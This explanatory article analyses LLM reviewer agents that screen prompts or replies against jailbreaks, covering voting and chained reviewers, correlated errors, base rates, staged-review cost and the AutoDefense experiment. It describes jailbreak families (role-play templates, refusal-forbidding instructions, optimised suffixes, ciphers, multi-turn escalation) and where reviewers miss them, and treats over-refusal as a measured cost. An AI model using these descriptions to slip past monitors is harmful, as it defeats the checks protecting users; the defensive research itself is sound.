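# Reviewer agents as a defence against jailbreaks: missed attacks, over-refusal and cost

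## What reviewer agents do and the two errors they make

A reviewer agent is a language model that checks what goes into or comes out of another language model and can block it. Developers use reviewers mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model's safety training would lead it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The model that answers the user is called the protected model here, though papers often call it the "victim" or "target". A reviewer can let something harmful through, which is a missed attack, or block something harmless, which is a false alarm. Adding reviewers can change both error rates, sometimes in opposite directions, and every extra check takes time and computing power.

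### Why safety training leaves room for jailbreaks

Developers train a chat model first to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. The refusal training works better on some inputs than on others.

Testers still get past safeguards in current systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested, although jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for attack plans. The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but testers then used common bypass techniques to get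 a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A public contest in November 2026 gives some idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those messages broke through. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Attackers can try many times, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Disguising a request can also greatly improve the odds. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack.

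*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a two-part explanation for such gaps that many later papers adopt. The first part is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks innocent in itself. The second part is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse one in that form.

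Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks based on it. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time, on all 32 requests from a set the developers had used in their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model). When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, it produced no forbidden behaviour, which is decent evidence that the attack had worked because of the conflict between aims rather than the oddity of the prompt. The case for mismatched generalization is more circumstantial because it rests on a guess about what the companies' safety data contained.

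Part of the weakness may lie in where refusal happens. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *SafeThinker* (2026) describes safety training as "shallow" because it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Let p₀ be the model before safety training and p the model after it. Beyond some early position T₀, the two give each next token nearly the same probability, given the text so far:

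p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ≈ p₀(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) for t > T₀

Once a model starts a reply without refusing, it is unlikely to refuse later in that reply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a related result for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identify a harmful prompt and lean towards refusal through most of their reasoning, but this tendency drops sharply in the last tokens before the reply.

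*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) makes a more general argument based on "refusal-escape directions", which are ways to move a model from refusing to answering without changing its reading of the request as harmful. The paper defines such a direction by starting with the small input change that most strongly moves the model towards answering, then subtracting whatever part also alters that reading. The remainder, if there is any, is a refusal-escape direction. The paper proves that several standard components of a language model generally contribute to these directions unless exact mathematical conditions hold. The rest of the network would have to cancel these contributions while still supporting ordinary answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. This trade-off depends on the proof's assumptions, among them that the model's sense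 of harm depends, locally, on a well-behaved set of directions in the input.

If a model can recognise harm without acting on it in this way, a separate reviewer looks promising because it only has to recognise harm, without also having to satisfy a user or continue a conversation. But the reviewer is usually a language model too, with gaps in its own training. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it guards. Otherwise, attackers can exploit abilities of the model that the mechanism lacks.

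### From prompt to release or refusal

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a deployment-level safeguard, separate from those that developers train into the model. Reviewer agents belong at this level, so a developer can add or replace one without retraining the protected model, and can use the same reviewer for several models. In their survey *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort such "guardrails" by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, during its computation, or after it has written a reply. Checks during the computation need access to the model's internals and usually rely on statistical classifiers, so a reviewer agent ordinarily reads the prompt, the reply or both.

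Suppose a user wants instructions for hotwiring a car and wraps the request in a jailbreak. If the system reviews prompts, the reviewer reads the message first and can block it before it reaches the protected model. If the message isn't blocked, the protected model writes either a refusal, in which case safety training was enough, or the instructions. If the system reviews replies, it holds the reply and passes it to the reviewer, usually with a statement of what the provider forbids. If the reviewer finds the reply acceptable, the system releases it unchanged; if not, the user gets a standard refusal.

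Checking the prompt is quicker and avoids generating a reply that nobody will see, but the reviewer has to recognise the attack however it is disguised. Checking the reply shows more directly what harm the attack has produced, but the reviewer has to wait for the reply to be written. A reviewer that reads both has the most context, but the attacker's text may work on it as it worked on the protected model. For this reason, *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with one, two and three reviewers, gives them only the reply, from which they infer what the user probably asked.

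A refusal looks much the same from outside whichever component produced it. *RefusalBench* (2026) put identical prompts about biological research to 19 models and got strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider predicted refusal, which the study attributes more to how users access the model than to the model itself. Security tests also have difficulty separating the components. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors of the model's reasoning all as safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found them for under $300 on two of four leading models and found none on the other two, where it estimates that a search would cost more than $14,000. These costs are for the whole system, so they don't show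 how much a reviewer contributed.

### One reviewer or several

In the simplest arrangement, a single reviewer answers a single question. Self Defense, an early example in the survey by Wang and colleagues, uses the protected model as the reviewer. The system shows the model its own reply and asks whether the content is harmful.

A chain of reviewer agents divides the task. In the three-agent version of AutoDefense, one agent analyses the intention behind the reply, another reconstructs the likely prompt, and a judge gives the verdict based on their analyses. A coordinator passes messages between them. If the intention analyser mistakes criminal instructions for educational material, the judge may well repeat the mistake, so the three agents are not three independent checks.

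Voting comes closer to that. Several reviewers judge the same item, and a rule combines their verdicts into one decision. The rule might block the item if any reviewer objects, or only if most do. This choice strongly affects the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. SmoothLLM, another method in the survey, also uses a vote but has no panel of reviewers. It makes several randomly altered copies of the user's prompt, collects the protected model's reply to each, and bases the vote on those replies, using a simple keyword check to tell refusals from answers.

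In a debate, reviewers read one another's arguments and can revise their verdicts before the final decision. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between models encouraged divergent thinking and improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Those findings are about solving problems and do not show that debating reviewers catch more jailbreaks. The reviewers could also persuade one another to make the same error.

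A guard model is a reviewer trained specifically for the job, whereas most reviewers are general-purpose models with written instructions. Llama Guard, for example, was trained to label text as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm. This training costs money upfront. A guard model can work alone, supply one of several votes or form part of a chain, as Llama Guard does in a four-agent version of AutoDefense.

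Wang and colleagues measure how much any of these arrangements delays responses and how much extra memory it uses on the graphics processors that run the models. The delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average time without it.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Each item that reaches a reviewer is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either allows it or blocks it.

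| | Reviewer allows it | Reviewer blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | Missed attack | Attack caught |
| **Harmless item** | Correct release | False alarm |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer fails to block, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Neither rate is enough to judge a reviewer by, since one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of model safety, makes the same point about models: if only refusals of harmful requests counted, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, can come from the protected model as well as from a reviewer's false alarms.

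The figure that papers quote most often is the attack success rate, the share of all attack prompts that end with a harmful reply reaching the user. Wang and colleagues define success by two conditions that must both hold: the guardrail allows the item, and the protected model's reply is harmful. When the system reviews only replies, this leads to a simple product. Let an attacker send N prompts, let H of them draw harmful replies from the protected model, and let the reviewer miss M of those replies. Without a reviewer the attack success rate is H/N. The miss rate is M/H. With the reviewer in place, M harmful replies reach the user, so

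attack success rate = M/N = (H/N) × (M/H) = undefended rate × miss rate

*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) repeats AutoDefense and reports raw counts. One attack template drew 190 harmful replies from 390 prompts, an undefended rate of 48.7%. A two-agent defence let 36 of those 190 replies through, a miss rate of 18.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives 9.2%, the share of all 390 prompts that produced a harmful reply the defence missed.

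A low attack success rate may therefore be due more to the protected model than to the reviewer, so comparing reviewers requires the miss rate. If that same two-agent defence, with its miss rate of 18.9%, protected a model that yields to only 5% of attacks, the attack success rate would be just under 1%, even though the reviewers would be no better.

When a reviewer checks prompts, the attack success rate is not simply the model's own rate multiplied by the share of attack prompts the reviewer passes. If 50 of 100 attack prompts would succeed without review, and the reviewer blocks only the 50 that the model would have refused, the attack success rate stays at 50%, whereas multiplying would give 25%. The relevant figure is the share of otherwise successful prompts that the reviewer passes.

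All three rates also depend on the grader, the person or model whose label of a reply as harmful or harmless is treated as correct. Zeng and colleagues look for stock refusal phrases and send the remaining replies to GPT-4, while Wit and Pang rely on GPT-4.1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) observes that the measured effectiveness of a defence depends on how a study defines and detects success.

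### What "false positive" means

The standard statistical names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", can mislead here because papers define them in opposite ways. In AutoDefense, Zeng and colleagues treat a harmful reply as the positive case, so a false positive is a safe reply that the defence refuses. Wit and Pang treat an ethical reply as the positive case, so their false positive is a missed attack, a harmful reply that the reviewers pass as ethical. They point out that AutoDefense uses the reverse convention, but a reader who compares the two abstracts would not know this. Wit and Pang's abstract says multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, "especially by reducing false negatives", but by their definitions a false negative is a harmless reply that the reviewers block. Reducing those errors helps users but has no bearing on resistance to attack.

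The denominators also differ. Wit and Pang divide both kinds of error by the total number of attack prompts, so their "false positive rate" is the attack success rate. In the example above, the two-agent defence also blocked 7 of 200 harmless replies, which is a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, but the paper's formula gives 1.8%.

### Families of attack

Reviewers do not miss all attacks equally often, so results need sorting by the kind of prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) groups attacks by the weakness they exploit. For judging reviewers it is more practical to go by what the attacker does, and six families cover most experiments:

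- Role-play templates tell the model to answer as a character without restrictions, and the same template serves for many different questions.
- Instructions that forbid refusal rule out the wording in which a model would normally decline.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that a search algorithm finds and adds to a request.
- Rewrites by another model come from an attacking model that drafts a prompt, reads the response and tries again.
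- Disguise by code or language puts the request into an encoding, a cipher or a language that safety training covered thinly.
- Multi-turn escalation starts from harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one by degrees, or splits it into innocent-looking parts.

Some of these attacks leave obvious traces in the prompt. Filters that measure how improbable a text is can catch unreadable suffixes, though Wang and colleagues note that they are of little use against anything else. Zeng and colleagues expect the type of attack to matter much less when the reviewer checks replies, because a harmful answer is harmful however the question was put. That seems right for attacks that change only the prompt, but less convincing for attacks that also shape the reply. If the protected model answers in a cipher or a rare language, the reviewer has to be able to read it.

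A reviewer that judges one reply at a time can also miss multi-turn attacks, because each reply may look harmless on its own. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) describes how a series of seemingly unrelated sub-questions can add up to a harmful conversation, and traces the success of these attacks partly to the scarcity of multi-turn dialogue in safety training. To catch such an attack, the reviewer would have to read the whole conversation, which means processing more text at every turn.

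## What probability predicts when reviewers are added

How much a second reviewer helps depends on the rule that combines the two verdicts and on how often the reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. Suppose their errors are also independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one reviewer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the second.

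If the system blocks an item when either reviewer flags it, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Both reviewers pass a harmless item 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to 3.96%. If the system blocks an item only when both reviewers flag it, the miss rate rises to 19%, because both catch an attack only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

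Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests, and Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas for any number of independent tests. For n reviewers with miss rates m₁ … mₙ and false-alarm rates a₁ … aₙ, they become:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any reviewer objects | m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ) |
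| Block only if all object | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ) | a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ |

Under either rule, each extra reviewer lowers one error rate and raises the other. Five reviewers like those above would miss almost no attacks but refuse 9.6% of harmless items if a single objection were enough to block. If all five had to object, they would miss 41% of attacks.

A majority vote can lower both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. With three independent reviewers, the majority is wrong when two or all three err. If each errs with probability e, this happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³. In the example, the miss rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.12%.

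This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that voters are independent and that each is right more often than wrong. The second assumption can fail for a particular family of attacks even if a reviewer does well on average. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of harmful replies in a rare language, a majority vote misses 64.8% of them.

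### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. For two reviewers that judge the same item, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that both miss an attack:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same attacks. The same formula works for false alarms, with a₁ and a₂ in place of m₁ and m₂ and possibly a different ρ. For the two reviewers in the example, with the same correlation for both kinds of error, it gives:

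| Correlation | Either objects: missed | Either objects: false alarms | Both object: missed | Both object: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.96% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

Correlation reduces both the benefit and the harm of each rule, as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain for medical tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. It reduces them by different amounts. At a correlation of 0.4, blocking when either reviewer objects misses more than four times as many attacks as it would if the reviewers were independent, but raises only a fifth fewer false alarms.

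An experiment by Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, produced figures close to those in this example. It tested reviewers of actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

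Yang also found that accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a reviewer adds. Extending the rules cut their own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. The fixed rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area they did not cover. No attacker in the experiment adapted to the defences, so the near-independence might not hold against someone who had studied the rules.

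Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. Upgrading every reviewer may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion that reviewers share.

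These multiple-choice figures don't carry over directly to reviewers. When the only verdicts are "allow" and "block", two reviewers that are both wrong must agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

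effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The effective number of such judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many vote. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, come closer to the reviewer's task, with 28 models that approved or rejected items such as computer programs and factual claims. Asking one model several times gave almost no new information, with a median correlation of 1.00. For openly available models from different families the average was about 0.6. These correlations describe the hidden scores that a statistical model assumes behind the votes, so they are higher than Kohli's measure would be for the same votes. In that statistical model,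 a majority of infinitely many reviewers, each right with probability p, still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, this is 4.9%. An unlimited panel of such reviewers would miss more attacks than three independent ones.

If the system blocks on any objection, its miss rate is the share of attacks that every reviewer misses. A developer has to count these joint misses directly because, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, even well-estimated pairwise correlations cannot determine their share for three or more models. On one set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times what a statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted.

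Voting can still help when errors overlap. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model sorted speakers at city council meetings, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. An equal vote gives weak members as much influence as strong ones, so a fair test compares the panel with its best member as well as with the average.

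Alotaibi and Ahmed provide the most direct evidence on jailbreaks, although only one of the seven defences they tested was a guard model. The others included text filters and classifiers that read the protected model's internal state. The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly aligned model from 2023, and the attacker optimised prompts against each defence. The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The researchers also tested four pairs of the other six defences, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Most of those six hardly reduced attack success when used alone, so the result is weak evidence about pairs of capable reviewers.

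The same experiment shows how the formulas can fail for false alarms. The researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and counted refusals by the protected model too. Tested separately, the seven defences refused 60% of these prompts between them, fewer than the 81% expected if their refusals were independent, because they often refused the same ones. Running together, they refused 83%. Two of the defences change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together these two caused refusals that neither caused alone.

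### Why a chain is not a vote

A chain of reviewers raises a similar problem. In the three-agent version of AutoDefense, the judge reads the other agents' analyses before giving the only verdict that counts, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires voters that do not influence one another. The chain's miss rate depends on how the judge responds to what it reads:

miss rate = q × (miss rate after a misleading analysis) + (1 − q) × (miss rate after a sound one)

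where q is the share of harmful replies that the earlier agents misread. Suppose q is 10% and the judge misses 3% of attacks after a sound analysis. If it accepts most misleading analyses and misses 80% of those attacks, the chain misses 10.7% overall. If it overrules most of them and misses only 20%, the chain misses 4.7%. The agents' separate miss rates would not reveal which of these happens.

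Experiments on other tasks give some reason to worry about deference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models under group pressure. Those that solved at least 70% of the tasks on their own conformed to the group's answer 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a classic experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, and in a chain those would be the borderline cases where a second opinion matters most. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models acting as judges change their verdicts when they see how a majority voted or who supposedly wrote an answer.

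Repeated discussion does not reliably correct such errors. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), agents based on a small Qwen model read one another's answers over several rounds. Between the first and fifth rounds, accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and rose from 82% to 83% on common-sense questions. On the other five tests it fell or barely changed.

In a chain, unlike a vote, an analysis may also point out a detail the judge would have overlooked. We can't tell from probability alone which effect is larger, so the case for a chain depends on experiments like AutoDefense.

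### Moving along a trade-off curve or improving it

A single reviewer can also catch more attacks if its developer makes it stricter. Suppose it scores each item for how harmful it looks, and the system blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless items. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off with one point for each threshold, showing the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of attacks caught on the vertical axis. A perfect reviewer would reach the top left corner, and one that guessed at random would stay on the diagonal.

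Changing the threshold moves the reviewer along its curve. A better reviewer has a higher curve, so it catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. If a reviewer gives only a verdict, telling it to block when in doubt has much the same effect as lowering a threshold.

Adding a second reviewer can do either. In the opening example, blocking when either reviewer objected raised the share of attacks caught from 90% to 99% and false alarms from 2% to 3.96%. The fair comparison is with a single reviewer made strict enough to block 3.96% of harmless items too. It would catch about 94% of attacks if its scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless items. The independent pair is therefore a real improvement, since it misses 1% of attacks and the stricter single reviewer misses about 6%. At a correlation of 0.4 between the reviewers, the advantage shrinks, with the pair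 missing 4.6% and the comparable single reviewer 6.9%. The pair also costs twice as much to run.

The curve also has an upper limit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the test that catches the most attacks at any given false-alarm rate. That test ranks items by how much more probable they are among attacks than among harmless traffic. A panel that reads the same text as a single reviewer cannot beat this test, so it can improve on the reviewer only to the extent that the reviewer falls short of it. Letting a reviewer see more, such as the whole conversation, can raise the limit.

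The best point on the curve depends on how serious each of the two errors is relative to the other. Li and Hai compared simple majorities with voting rules chosen to reflect this, and the chosen rules reduced the error, weighted by seriousness, by about 16%. Roughly four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for seriousness, and the rest from also allowing for correlation.

### When attacks are rare

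The number of false alarms per caught attack also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its reviewer catches 85% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer catches 85 attacks but also blocks 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is an attack. On a test set with 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, the same reviewer would appear excellent because it would catch 85 attacks with only one false alarm.

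Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intruder. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only two thirds of a detector's alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem remained. Axelsson worried mainly that security staff would learn to ignore alarms. When a reviewer blocks requests automatically, false alarms instead affect users, whose legitimate requests are refused.

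At this base rate, the number of harmless requests refused depends heavily on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. With a second, independent reviewer of the same quality, blocking when either objects would catch about 98 attacks but refuse 19,898 harmless requests. Blocking only when both object would catch 72 attacks and refuse 100 harmless requests. If the reviewers' errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, the same rule would catch 77 attacks and refuse about 4,060 harmless requests, some 40 times as many.

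### The cost of staged review

Running two reviewers on every request also doubles the bill, or worse if the second is a larger model. Staged review, which some deployed systems use, runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on what the first check flags. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per item, the expected cost is

cost per item = c₁ + s × c₂

where s is the share escalated to the second stage. With a base rate b, that share is

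s = b(1 − m₁) + (1 − b)a₁

When attacks are rare, s is close to a₁, so the first stage's false alarms largely determine the cost. In the example of a million requests, the first stage escalates 10,084, or about 1%. If the second stage costs 50 times as much as the first, the average cost per request is 1.5 times that of the first stage alone, compared with 51 times if both stages check every request. Replacing costs with times in the same formula gives the average delay, but only users whose requests are flagged wait for the second check.

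Staged review blocks a request only if both stages object, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Fanshawe and colleagues note that in medical testing, a case the first test misses never reaches the second, however good the second is. The first stage therefore needs a low miss rate, even if it raises many false alarms.

Suppose the first stage catches 98% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, while the second catches 95% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the system catches 93 of the 100 attacks, blocks about 1,000 harmless requests and costs 6 units per request. The second stage alone would catch 95 attacks, block 9,999 harmless requests and cost 50 units per request. But the harmless requests that reach the second stage are those that looked suspicious enough for the first to flag, so the second stage's false-alarm rate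 on them will probably be higher than 1%. At 5%, the system would block about 5,000 harmless requests.

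## AutoDefense: an experiment with one, two and three reviewers

AutoDefense, a chain of reviewers, dates from March 2024, and the models in the original experiment are long out of date. It is still a useful starting point because Zeng and colleagues ran the same test with one, two and three agents on nine models, so readers can compare the effect of adding agents with that of changing the model. Wit and Pang repeated part of the experiment, and designers of newer defences were still using AutoDefense as a baseline in 2026.

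### From the reply back to the prompt

AutoDefense shows its reviewers only the reply, to keep the attacker's instructions away from them. Another advantage, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that the system leaves the user's prompt unchanged and so doesn't lower the quality of the replies it releases.

An input agent first puts the reply into a template along with three rules from OpenAI's usage policy: obey the law, don't use the service to harm yourself or others, and don't use its output to harm others. The review then has three steps:

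1. Infer the intention behind the text, including anything it implies without stating.
2. Reconstruct the likely prompt by writing three plain requests that could have produced the text.
3. Judge whether the text is acceptable in the light of both analyses.

The most unusual step in the design is reconstructing a plain request from the reply, which should trigger the reviewer's own safety training. In one example, GPT-3.5 explained in general terms how to create a fake identity. The reviewers concluded that the text would help people commit fraud, reconstructed requests such as one for instructions on making a fake ID, and rejected the reply. An output agent then replaced it with a standard refusal.

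The three versions of AutoDefense divide the steps as follows:

| Version | Infers the intention | Reconstructs the prompt | Gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Single reviewer | Single reviewer | Single reviewer |
| Two agents | Analyser | Analyser | Judge |
| Three agents | Intention analyser | Prompt analyser | Judge |

In the one-agent version, the model follows a single prompt to work through all three steps in order. The other versions add the coordinator, which calls on the agents in a fixed order and does no reviewing itself. Each agent has its own instructions and a worked example, which the others can't see. Before the verdict, the coordinator repeats the rules and shows the judge the original reply again, so the judge could in principle notice that an analysis was wrong.

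In each test, all the agents use the same model, so "three reviewers" means one model answering three different prompts and giving one verdict.

### What the experiment measured

The protected model was GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues took 390 harmful questions from 13 categories, such as illegal activity and hate speech, and added a jailbreak prompt with instructions to avoid refusing and to start the reply cooperatively. They chose this attack because it worked best on GPT-3.5 among those they tried. They collected five replies to each question, 1,950 in total, of which 55.74%, or about 1,087, were harmful. Without a jailbreak, only 2.82% of attempts succeeded.

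For harmless text, the researchers sampled 1,000 requests with ready-made answers from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as writing feedback for an employee. Before running the large test, they wrote the agents' prompts and chose the settings using a separate, smaller set of questions, so they are less likely to have fitted the system to the test.

However, the harmless items, such as employee feedback, were easy to recognise as harmless, so we can learn little from the false-alarm rates about how the defence would handle legitimate questions on medicine, chemistry or computer security. The harmful and harmless texts also came from different sources, and only the harmful ones were produced by an attack that specified how they should begin.

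The "harmful" label is also debatable for some replies. One question asked which stocks to buy for maximum returns, and GPT-3.5 listed Amazon, Apple and other large technology companies. A single LLaMA-2-13b reviewer allowed the reply. Three agents blocked it, partly on the ground that giving investment advice without a licence is illegal. Zeng and colleagues present this as three agents reasoning better than one, but many users would call it a false alarm.

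### How much the first reviewer achieved

In the headline result, three agents running on LLaMA-2-13b, a small open model from Meta, cut the attack success rate from 55.74% to 7.95%. A single reviewer on the same model cut it to 9.44%, achieving 97% of that reduction. Of the roughly 1,087 harmful replies, the single reviewer missed about 184 (16.9%) and the three agents missed about 155 (14.3%).

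Two smaller tests suggest that a difference of this size may not be reliable. When the protected model was Vicuna-13B under a role-play attack, attack success was 5.23% with one agent, 5.49% with two and 5.38% with three. When it was Mixtral, the figures were 10.31%, 11.28% and 9.84%. The one-agent figure for Mixtral has a reported margin of ±1.48 points, about three times the difference between the one-agent and three-agent figures. The paper gives no margins for the main experiment.

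The wording of the reviewer's instructions seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. Self Defense, which asks a model whether a reply is harmful, left attack success at 43.64% in the main test. Zeng and colleagues attribute their single reviewer's much better result to its step-by-step analysis. Llama Guard, given both the prompt and the reply, left attack success at 21.28%. OpenAI's moderation filter hardly reduced attack success, leaving it at 53.79%.

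Zeng and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for these rival defences, so part of AutoDefense's lead could come from stricter reviewing. Three LLaMA-2-13b agents blocked 6.76% of the harmless items, or about one in 15. A public chatbot that refused ordinary requests at that rate would annoy a lot of people, though the researchers describe the effect on normal requests as minimal.

### Results for all nine models

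The headline model turns out to be unusual. The table gives false alarms and attack success, in per cent, for every model that served as the reviewer:

| Reviewing model | False alarms, 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | Attack success, 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 7.44 | 12.87 | 13.95 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 17.16 | 40.26 | 37.32 | 10.87 | 3.49 | 3.13 |
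| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.24 | 6.58 | 6.76 | 9.44 | 8.77 | 7.95 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 3.00 | 5.34 | 13.12 | 11.69 | 10.92 | 6.05 |
| Mistral-7b | 3.98 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 12.31 | 21.95 | 22.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 2.22 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 11.59 | 14.05 | 12.77 |
| Vicuna-7b | 37.84 | 5.18 | 2.40 | 13.33 | 18.21 | 22.31 |
| Vicuna-13b | 2.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 26.00 | 26.72 | 26.15 |
| Vicuna-33b | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.64 | 28.31 | 28.67 | 23.59 |

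Going from one agent to three lowered attack success for four of the nine models and raised it for the other five. False alarms fell for seven. Both rates fell only for LLaMA-2-13b and Vicuna-33b. On average, attack success rose slightly, from 14.6% to 15.4%, while false alarms fell from 9.2% to 7.1%. Zeng and colleagues wrote in a blog post about the system that adding agents "generally improves defense performance, especially for LLaMA-2 models". Attack success did fall for the LLaMA-2 models, but not for the nine models as a group.

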